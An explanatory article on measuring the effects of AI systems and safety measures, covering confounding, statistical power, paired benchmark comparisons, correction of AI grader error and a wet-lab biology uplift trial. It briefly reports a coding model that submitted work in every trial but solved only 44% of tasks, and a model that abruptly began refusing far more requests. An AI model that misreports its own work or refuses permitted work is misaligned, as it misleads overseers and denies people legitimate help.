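# Measuring the effects of AI systems and safety measures: causal inference, counterfactual evaluation and statistical power

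## What it means to measure the effect of an AI system

Measuring the effect of an AI system means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, usually from a group of similar people, tasks or conversations that did not involve the system. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies when such a group is a good enough substitute. Its methods developed in agriculture, medicine and economics, and researchers now use them to test, for example, whether a coding assistant speeds up programmers or whether a change in training has made a model safer. Trials that compare people who have an AI system with people who don't are called human uplift studies. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer because not all such trials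 find an improvement.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a safety filter, a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks those it classes as harmful. The company wants to know how much harm the filter prevents. It could compare the number of harmful replies before and after the filter's launch, or compare conversations with and without the filter, but either comparison could mislead it badly.

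### Potential outcomes

Every conversation has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the filter on and Y(0) the outcome with the filter off; the value is 1 if the conversation contains a harmful reply and 0 if it contains none. The notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 thesis on agricultural experiments, and the statistician Donald Rubin later extended it to studies without randomisation. The filter's effect on one conversation is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). A value of −1 means that the filter prevented a harm, and 0 that it changed nothing. A value of +1 means that it caused a harm, which could happen if a blunt refusal reached someone in distress who would otherwise have had a helpful answer. Five invented conversations show the arithmetic:

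| Conversation | Y(0), filter off | Y(1), filter on | Y(1) − Y(0) | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | filter on: 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | filter off: 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | filter on: 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | +1 | filter off: 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | −1 | filter off: 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | |

The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean of these differences over the whole population of conversations (E stands for expected value). Here it is −0.2, because the filter cuts the share of harmful conversations from three in five to two in five. The company, however, has only the last column, because each conversation takes place once, with the filter either on or off. Statisticians call this missing half of the data the fundamental problem of causal inference. In the last column, one in two filtered conversations was harmful, compared with one in three unfiltered ones,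 so the filter seems to increase harm.

The problem is less severe for a single chatbot reply, because a developer can run the same prompt with and without the filter and compare the results. This comes close to seeing both outcomes. It does not work for a whole conversation with a real person or for anything the user does afterwards. In a conversation, what the user types next depends on the reply.

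### Confounding and randomisation

Collecting more conversations solves the problem of a tiny sample, but a worse problem can remain. Suppose that 1,000 of the company's conversations are risky and 1,000 are ordinary. Without the filter, 18% of the risky conversations and 2% of the ordinary ones turn harmful. With it, the rates are 15% and 1%. Using the filter on all 2,000 conversations would therefore lower the harm rate from 10% to 8%. Now suppose the company's staff choose where to use the filter, and reasonably turn it on for 800 of the risky conversations and only 200 of the ordinary ones.

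| Who decides | Filter on | Filter off | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 122 harmful of 1,000 (12.2%) | 52 harmful of 1,000 (5.2%) | +7.0 points |
| Chance | 80 harmful of 1,000 (8%) | 100 harmful of 1,000 (10%) | −2.0 points |

In the first row a filter that reduces harm in both kinds of conversation appears to more than double it. The riskiness of the conversation is a confounder: it affects both who gets the filter and how likely harm is. The false result splits exactly into two parts:

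E[Y | on] − E[Y | off] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | on] + (E[Y(0) | on] − E[Y(0) | off])

The first term on the right is the filter's true effect on the conversations that received it. It is −2.6 points, the average of a 3-point fall in 800 risky conversations and a 1-point fall in 200 ordinary ones. The bracket, which a causal study has to reduce to zero, is the gap the two groups would have shown if neither had been filtered, 14.8% against 5.2%, or +9.6 points. The two terms sum to +7.0 points.

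A study also has to specify its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. The effect on the conversations that staff picked (−2.6 points) and the effect on all conversations (−2.0 points) are both correct answers to different questions.

One way to remove the bracketed term is to compare risky conversations with risky ones (15% against 18%) and ordinary with ordinary (1% against 2%), then average the two gaps. This recovers the 2-point fall, provided that staff recorded which conversations looked risky. If they acted on a hunch they didn't record, adjustment can't correct for it. Randomisation needs no such record, because when a coin toss decides which conversations get the filter, neither riskiness nor anything else about the conversation can influence the choice. The second row of the table shows the result when chance puts 500 conversations of each kind in each arm. An actual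 draw would be a little uneven, and statistical tests allow for that.

Random assignment must give every conversation some chance of having the filter on and some chance of having it off. If the filter is always on for users under 18, the trial provides no data on what they would see without it. The same gap hampers off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform.

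### What a trial takes for granted

Randomisation removes confounding, but the comparison still rests on two assumptions. The first is that the intervention is stable, so that everyone in an arm gets the same thing. AI products change without notice. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, one of whom found while planning an experiment that the model to be tested had begun refusing far more requests. The team could no longer access the earlier version. If such an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison may still be valid, but it measures the effect of a system that changed during the study. If the update reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm no longer receive the same intervention.

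The second assumption is that one unit's assignment does not affect another unit's outcome. In the filter trial it could easily fail. Suppose ten users whose requests the filter blocked open a new conversation, land in the unfiltered arm and get what they asked for. The harm rate in that arm rises from 10% to nearly 11%, and the measured reduction is almost three points, though about a third of the harm counted as prevented has only moved to the other arm. The usual remedy is to randomise users rather than conversations, which reduces precision because conversations by the same user resemble one another. It is at least as common for the control group to get access to the treatment. A patient in a drug trial's control group will seldom get the drug, whereas anyone in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot, which makes the two arms more alike and shrinks the measured effect.

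Some designs can test for spillover. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in which patients who booked appointments online were randomly assigned to receive or not receive a link to a medical chatbot. Doctors who saw several patients prepared by the chatbot might have started treating all their patients differently, so the researchers randomised the doctors first. Patients of 117 doctors could receive the link, and patients of another 62 could not. Patients without the link had similar outcomes in both groups, so there was no sign of spillover, at least while few patients were using the chatbot.

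### Being offered a tool and using it

Patients opened the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%) for which they had the link. When use is this low, the effect of being offered a tool can be quite different from the effect of using it, though people often confuse the two.

The first comes from comparing everyone who got the link with everyone who did not, whether or not they clicked. Researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis, and, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, it keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned. At the hospital, the offer lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. Comparing only the users with the control group would bring confounding back, because the users were younger than the rest, more often men and more often in work.

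Chen and colleagues calculated the effect of use from the effect of the offer by assuming that the link changed nothing for patients who ignored it. The whole 4.6-point fall would then come from the 17.1% who used the chatbot, so the fall among them would be 4.6 / 0.171, or about 27 points. But the hospital also sent these patients a message encouraging them to use the tool, and if the message alone changed what they asked of their doctors, 27 points would be too high. The estimate also applies only to the kind of patient who clicks the link. The hospital's managers need the effect of the offer when they decide whether to send out links, while the effect of use is closer to what a patient about to open the chatbot would want to know.

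When nearly everyone who is offered an AI tool uses it, the effect of offering the tool is close to the effect of using it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) studied a trial of licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which over 90% of the workers who had access tried it at least once. But many did not use it regularly, and some workers in the control group obtained licences anyway, so how close the two effects are depends on what counts as use.

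### Chance, confidence and power

In the randomised filter trial, 100 of 1,000 conversations were harmful in the unfiltered arm and 80 of 1,000 in the filtered arm. A different random assignment would have given slightly different counts. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary across such assignments, and for a proportion p among n units it is √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.95 percentage points for the unfiltered arm and 0.86 for the filtered arm. The standard error of the difference between the arms is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 1.28 percentage points.

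A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 0.5 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Because this interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Such a test can produce a false positive or miss a real effect. The false-positive rate, α, is the probability of finding an effect when there is none, and is conventionally set at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, and the conventional target is 80%. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) trace this target to the judgement that a false positive is about four times as serious as a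 miss. That weighting suits a trial of a new teaching method better than a check on whether a new model does more harm than the old one, where a miss may be the more serious mistake.

The two conventions fix the size of a trial. To detect a change from a proportion p₁ to a proportion p₂, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

units. The two constants, which Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, list with others for stricter or looser tests, have a simple reading. An estimate must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect lay exactly there, half of all trials would fall short by bad luck, so it has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out for 80% of them to succeed.

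For the filter, p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.08. The squared constant is 7.85, the sum in the numerator is 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The result is about 3,200 conversations per arm. The squared difference in the denominator makes small effects expensive: a filter half as effective, one that lowers harm from 10% to 9%, would take about 13,500. Rare harms are more expensive still, even when the filter removes the same fifth of them:

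| Harm rate without filter | Harm rate with filter | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.08% (0.8 in 1,000) | 353,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.008% | 3.5 million |

Each tenfold drop in the base rate requires a trial about ten times as large. The most serious harms an AI system might cause are presumably among the rarest, and so among the hardest to measure with a trial.

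*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a false-positive rate of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the required sample size from 3,200 to about 5,400. Real studies tend to be much smaller. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With participants split evenly between two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, a study of that size has 80% power only to detect effects about as large as a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75%.

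### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The filter in the example works by assumption, but the trial with 1,000 conversations per arm produced an interval that included zero. A trial of that size has about 35% power to detect a 2-point fall, so it would miss the effect roughly two times out of three. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest it would find with 80% power, is a fall of about 3.4 points. The interval means that the filter might cut harm nearly in half or might slightly increase it. A company that wrote "the filter had no effect" would be wrong, because the trial was too small to detect the effect reliably.

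Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. In this trial, an estimate must reach about 2.5 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true 2-point fall by at least a quarter. Naqvi and colleagues therefore advise planners to treat published effects as upper bounds.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much prompt wording affects the verdicts of AI models that grade other models' answers, applied this check to its own results. In 36 of 87 comparisons, the minimum detectable effect was larger than the reported effect. The paper therefore pooled its comparisons for its main claims and did not treat small estimates as evidence of small effects. To show that a change makes things no worse, researchers have to decide in advance the largest worsening they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

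The problem is sharpest in safety testing, where developers often report that a model gave no harmful replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. It ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100, and 80% power would take about 3,680 prompts per model. Those figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall in harm; a two-sided test, which the formula above assumes, would need 4,670. The percentages are rough because the 1% rate is assumed and the suites do not all measure the same thing. Zero harmful replies to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, puts the true rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. That result is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but hardly any evidence against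 a rate of 0.1%, since a model with the higher rate would almost never give 520 harmless replies, while one with the lower rate would do so 59% of the time.

### Three kinds of validity

A trial can be large, random and significant and still fail to support its conclusion. The usual scheme sorts such failures into three kinds. Construct validity concerns whether the things a study manipulates and measures are the things it talks about. Internal validity is about whether the difference it found is the effect of the intervention, and external validity about whether that effect would carry over to other people, tasks and settings. (Kelly and colleagues keep a fourth heading for the statistical matters above, such as power.)

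One study of a safety measure illustrates all three. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that alerts people to risks while they talk to ChatGPT or Claude, and tracked how their behaviour changed from week to week. Its measure of trust in the second week could not fully separate trust in the chatbot from the reassurance of having the extension installed, which weakens construct validity. The changes between weeks might have come from the nudges, but they might equally have come from different tasks or from participants' growing awareness that they were in a study about chatbot risks. Because of this threat to internal validity, the paper only describes the changes and makes no causal claim. External validity is limited because the participants were paid Americans from an online panel who already used chatbots and were able to install a browser extension. Newcomers to chatbots,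 or people who chat in another language, might respond differently.

### Causal questions in building models

Developers of AI models face these problems daily, mostly without a trial. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, argue that many decisions in building a large language model are causal questions, though developers seldom treat them that way. Two examples are how performance would change if the training data contained more computer code, and whether a cheaper model would have answered a query as well. In the paper's notation, a developer makes a choice A in a context X and observes an outcome Y. The quantity of interest is Y(a), the outcome that would have followed if the choice had been a. The safety filter is the simplest case, with two values of a.

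The paper's main example is a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several models. If it sends the hard queries to the largest model, the logs will show that model doing worse than it would on an average query, just as the staff's choices made the filter look harmful. Comparing average scores in the logs therefore underrates the largest model, and collecting more logs of the same kind will not fix this. This is a position paper, with no experiment and no count of how often developers make this mistake, though it cites work in which correcting for the router's past choices improved routing substantially. A company that can send a small share of queries to models at random has a simpler solution, and the case for elaborate corrections is strongest where experiments are expensive, as with the choice of training data.

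Frauen and colleagues separate two questions that are easy to confuse when a dataset is large. The first is whether the effect can be determined from the data at all, and the second is how precisely it can be estimated. Suppose a developer scores two versions of a chatbot with an AI judge that favours long answers, and has no human ratings for comparison. Grading another million answers with the judge will narrow the confidence interval but leave the bias in the estimate. A modest sample of human ratings of the same answers would let the developer estimate the judge's bias and subtract it.

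## Comparing two models on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A developer comparing two AI models can give both models every question. Neither model then gets harder questions than the other, so the confounding that distorted the router's logs cannot occur. Chance still affects the result, because different questions would have produced different scores, and a model that answers the same question twice may be right once and wrong once. If model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 82%, the developer needs to know how easily chance alone could produce a gap of that size before concluding that B is better.

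### Questions as a sample

Developers have usually just printed the higher score in bold. Miller (2024), who worked at the AI company Anthropic, applied the ordinary statistics of experiments to the problem in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller proposed treating the questions as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar questions and estimating the model's average score over the whole pool. The standard error, calculated as for the conversations in the filter trial, is 1.26 percentage points for model A and 1.21 for model B.

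Benchmark questions are not really drawn at random from a pool, since people write or collect them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, addresses this problem. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If only the 1,000 questions matter, the randomness of the answers is the only source of chance, and the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide. If the questions stand for a larger set, the formula is valid. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. Most people who read a benchmark score care about generalised accuracy, so the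 rest of this section treats the questions as a sample.

### Pairing the answers

The crudest comparison treats the two scores as if each model had answered its own separate set of questions. The standard error of the gap is then √(1.26² + 1.21²) = 1.75 points, and a gap of 2 points is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to find the same questions hard. If the set happens to be easy, both scores rise and the gap between them barely changes. Miller's paired standard error takes this into account:

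SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results, question by question. With r = 0.6 the standard error falls to 1.11 points, and the same gap is 1.8 standard errors from zero. The counts behind these figures show why pairing helps:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 748 | 52 | 800 |
| A wrong | 72 | 128 | 200 |
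| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

On 876 questions the models were both right or both wrong, and those questions give no reason to prefer either. The comparison rests on the other 124, of which B won 72 and A won 52. A fair coin tossed 124 times would give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, so the evidence for B is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% standard. (The test that uses only the disagreements is McNemar's test.)

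Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. Under the power formula from the filter trial, detecting a true 2-point gap with 80% power takes about 6,000 questions if the developer ignores the pairing. Replacing the sum of the two variances with the variance of the paired differences reduces this to about 2,400. The developer has 1,000 questions, so even with pairing it would detect such a gap a little under half the time.

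Counting wins across several benchmarks is no substitute for this calculation. Miller gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions in several languages. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the 5,000 problems of MATH. Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points. HumanEval is too small to settle a 3-point difference. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems in ten languages each, so they provide less evidence than 2,500 independent questions would.

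### Related questions and repeated answers

A model that cannot solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Swahili too. The ten versions form a cluster, and the ordinary standard error is too small because it counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence. Miller's remedy comes from the social sciences. For each pair of questions in the same cluster, it multiplies the two questions' deviations from the average score, and adds the sum of these products, divided by n², to the squared standard error. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and nothing changes. If they agree perfectly, each cluster counts as one observation. Miller calculated both versions on results from Anthropic's models:

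| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors. DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension with several questions on each passage, yet clustering matters far more for DROP. A rule of thumb for all benchmarks would be unreliable, so the developer has to calculate the correction from the scores. An alternative is to use multilevel models, which estimate the variation between topics, questions and repeated answers together. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a framework for them called HiBayES.

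The randomness of the answers is easier to reduce, because a developer can ask each question several times and average the results. If each model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of the paired gap is

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

where ω² is the variance between questions in the models' true difference, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single answer around each model's own success rate on that question. More answers shrink only the σ terms. Miller's example has 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and both σ² terms equal to 1/6. Raising K from 1 to 10 cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further sampling gains little, since even an unlimited number of answers would leave it at about 6.6 points. The ten answers to a question are themselves a cluster, so the developer should average them before calculating the standard error rather than count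 1,980 separate observations.

Miller also concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that 969 are enough to detect a 3-point gap. That calculation leaves out the randomness of the models' answers. With the σ² terms from the 198-question example included, detecting the same gap would take about 3,900 questions with one answer per question, or about 1,260 with ten answers per question.

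Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the benchmark. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance of the scores is then 1/4, the same as for one random answer per question. Averaging many answers per question at the normal temperature would bring it down towards 1/12. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score, in which case the developer has measured a different system from the one people use.

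### Detectable effects in recent studies

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) did report them when they compared nine models on MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks. They calculated the minimum detectable effect of a paired comparison on each benchmark. It ranged from 0.7 points on MedDialog, where models summarise conversations between doctors and patients, to 9.2 points on RaceBias, where models have to recognise racially biased answers. The nine models' average scores over all the benchmarks range from 67 to 77, and two models would have to differ by nearly that much on RaceBias for a paired comparison to detect the difference reliably.

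Bedi and colleagues go too far in taking these figures as support for the significance of the differences they found. A minimum detectable effect is the smallest gap a benchmark would usually detect, and each observed gap still needs its own test. Comparing every pair of nine models on 35 benchmarks also takes 1,260 tests, 36 per benchmark. Even if all nine models were equally good, about 63 of those tests would be expected to show a significant difference at the 5% level.

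The simplest protection against false positives from multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This reduces statistical power, as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They looked for attributes that sway a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications but that the model never gives as a reason. For each attribute, they wrote pairs of applications that differed, as far as possible, only in that attribute, and applied McNemar's test to the pairs that received different decisions. They tested between 30 and 190 attributes per model, so the threshold for each test was between 0.0003 and 0.0016 instead of 0.05. With 1,600 pairs, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the minimum detectable effect from 3.1 to 4.6 points. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they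 may have missed smaller biases.

Their results also show how much pairing matters. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The paired test gives a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if religion made no difference) of less than one in a million. But the published 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, barely excluding zero. An interval consistent with the test would run from about 2.2 to 5.2, so the published one was probably calculated without accounting for the pairing.

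Clustering can reduce a study's statistical power even more than a strict significance threshold does. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether an AI model's earlier verdicts influence its later ones when it grades many items in one conversation. The study had 8,387 observations, but they came from only 63 test items, each judged by up to 12 models under many conditions. The correlation between observations of the same item was just 0.066. The standard correction is to divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × correlation, where m is the average cluster size. With 133 observations per item, the design effect was about 9.7, which left an effective sample of roughly 870. That was still enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations after a Bonferroni correction for 22 tests. The overall effect was 0.17 standard deviations, or about 5 points more "no" verdicts, but it would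 shrink to 0.025 under the least favourable assumption about the 7% of responses that could not be classified as yes or no.

Some researchers calculate their power and find it inadequate, as happened with many of the comparisons in JudgeSense. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines studies that ask a model the same question repeatedly to see which brands it recommends. Several earlier studies by the same research group used five runs per question. In simulations, five runs had only 15% to 19% power to detect even a large difference, and 80% power required 15 to 25 runs. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells audits of this kind, and the paper's second version withdraws results from the first that turned out to come from synthetic data. The power figures are new calculations and apply only to questions about brands.

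### When an AI model does the grading

The standard errors above assume that each score is correct. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but developers increasingly use another AI model to grade free-text answers, and graders make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the resulting bias with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader recognises, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. If θ is the true rate, the grader reports on average

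θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

If a chatbot gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, and a grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the reported rate of harmful replies is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. If a new safety measure halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only to 2.4%, so a 50% reduction looks like a reduction of about 15%.

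The true rate equals the reported rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Here that is 0.88% / 0.88, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It needs accurate error rates, which come from a sample of replies that humans have also labelled. If the developer estimates the false-positive rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected harm rate falls to 0.4%. Estimating the false-positive rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 replies that humans have judged harmless. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval includes this extra uncertainty.

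A newer method, prediction-powered inference, directly corrects the grader's average over a large set by adding the average of the human score minus the grader's score on a small labelled sample. If humans find 10 harmful replies in a labelled sample of 1,000 and the grader flags 29, the correction is −1.9 percentage points, so a grader average of 2.9% on the large set becomes 1.0%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that combining the two makes sense because the labelled sample alone gives a noisy estimate and the grader alone gives a biased one.

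How much the grader adds depends on how closely its verdicts correlate with human ones. In the example, the simplest version of the method is less precise than ignoring the grader, because false alarms add more noise than the correct flags remove. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when it matches humans poorly. This reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between human and grader, which is about 0.27 here, so 1,000 human labels give the precision of about 1,400 without the grader. If the grader instead marks ordinary answers, 80% of them correct, with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the squared correlation is 0.67 and 1,000 labels give the precision of about 3,000. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using from about 0.4 and too poor below 0.2. A grader that seems accurate may therefore save little human work when harms are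 rare.

Whether current AI graders make estimates more precise depends on the task. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. On comparisons of this kind, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven AI graders, even after the Rogan-Gladen correction, gave more precise estimates than the human labels alone. On a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, a smaller model did give more precise estimates.

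When two models are compared, the grader may also err more often on one than on the other. Suppose two chatbots are both harmful 1% of the time, but the second writes more bluntly and the grader wrongly flags 3% of its harmless replies instead of 2%. The reported rates are 2.9% and 3.9%. With 10,000 replies from each, the gap is almost four standard errors, although the true difference is zero. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on the first chatbot gives 1.0% and 2.1%, so the second still looks twice as harmful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case on biology questions, where a shared correction made the better of two models look worse with apparent confidence. Labeling some answers from each model by hand guards against this, but it gives up part of the saving that made an AI grader attractive.

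Tests on uncorrected AI grades can give false positives even when the grader agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations, they gave the most false positives when agreement was "almost perfect", for many measures of agreement on numeric scores. This is probably because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one model produces a statistically significant difference.

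### What a precise score leaves open

With enough questions and a corrected grader, a developer can establish that model B would beat model A on new questions of the same kind. A larger sample does not show whether the questions resemble the work people want done, which is a matter of construct and external validity. Jarmak (2026) adds in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a passing score supports a claim about ability only if the model has not already seen the solutions and the check rejects wrong ones. One coding model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

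In medicine, Bedi and colleagues note that models reach about 99% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care use real patient records. MedHELM is closer to hospital work, with tasks such as writing notes and identifying billing codes, and 12 of its new benchmarks draw on health records. Its scores still compare one model's output with another's, and the effect on patients also depends on what doctors ask, whether they believe the answer and what they would have done on their own. If doctors would have correctly answered the 20 extra questions that model B gets right, switching from A to B would not improve their decisions.

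## The wet-lab trial of AI help for novices

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by Luca Righetti for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Much of the concern about AI and biological weapons, however, is that a model could help untrained people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. These benchmarks don't test that, but a human uplift study can. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest one yet in a physical ("wet") laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported that AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. However, so few people in either group succeeded that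 the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Design

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups had already taken the same four-hour course on using AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks with very little instruction. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

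The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: culturing cells, molecular cloning and producing a harmless virus. Someone trying to make a virus from scratch would need all of these skills, so Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* treats this outcome as the most direct measure of risk.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' work before passing it on. The team had registered the primary outcome and the statistical test in advance, which stops researchers from choosing whichever outcome looks best afterwards. It later lowered the success threshold for virus production and replaced the planned test, which is unreliable when successes are few, with Fisher's exact test. It made both changes before anyone could see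 the results by group.

### Results

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, and five people without it.

| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
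| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The tests are one-sided, so they can detect only a benefit from AI. The results are intention-to-treat, meaning that the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions are counted in the groups they were randomly assigned to.

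Cell culture came closest to statistical significance, and people with AI also completed it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis excludes people based on their attendance after randomisation, and because cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes that Hong and colleagues tested without correcting for multiple testing.

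The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are far from independent, because everyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four. A group that merely started more tasks would therefore tend to lead at most later steps too. A model that treats each person's furthest step as a single observation gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

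### Why the trial had so little power

The team had to guess success rates to choose a sample size. Its simulations assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. If success at each task were independent of the others, 13% of the group would complete all three. The team expected people who did well at cell culture to do well at virus production too, which raised the figure to 18.8%. The same reasoning gave 40.4% for the AI group. For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, the two constants in the power formula are 1.645 and 1.28, and the formula gives 72 people per arm. The team's slightly different version gives 75.

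The guess for cell culture was about right, but only 18% of the internet group succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. Only 6.6% completed all three tasks, a third of the planned figure. With five such successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant difference, a success rate more than two and a half times as high.

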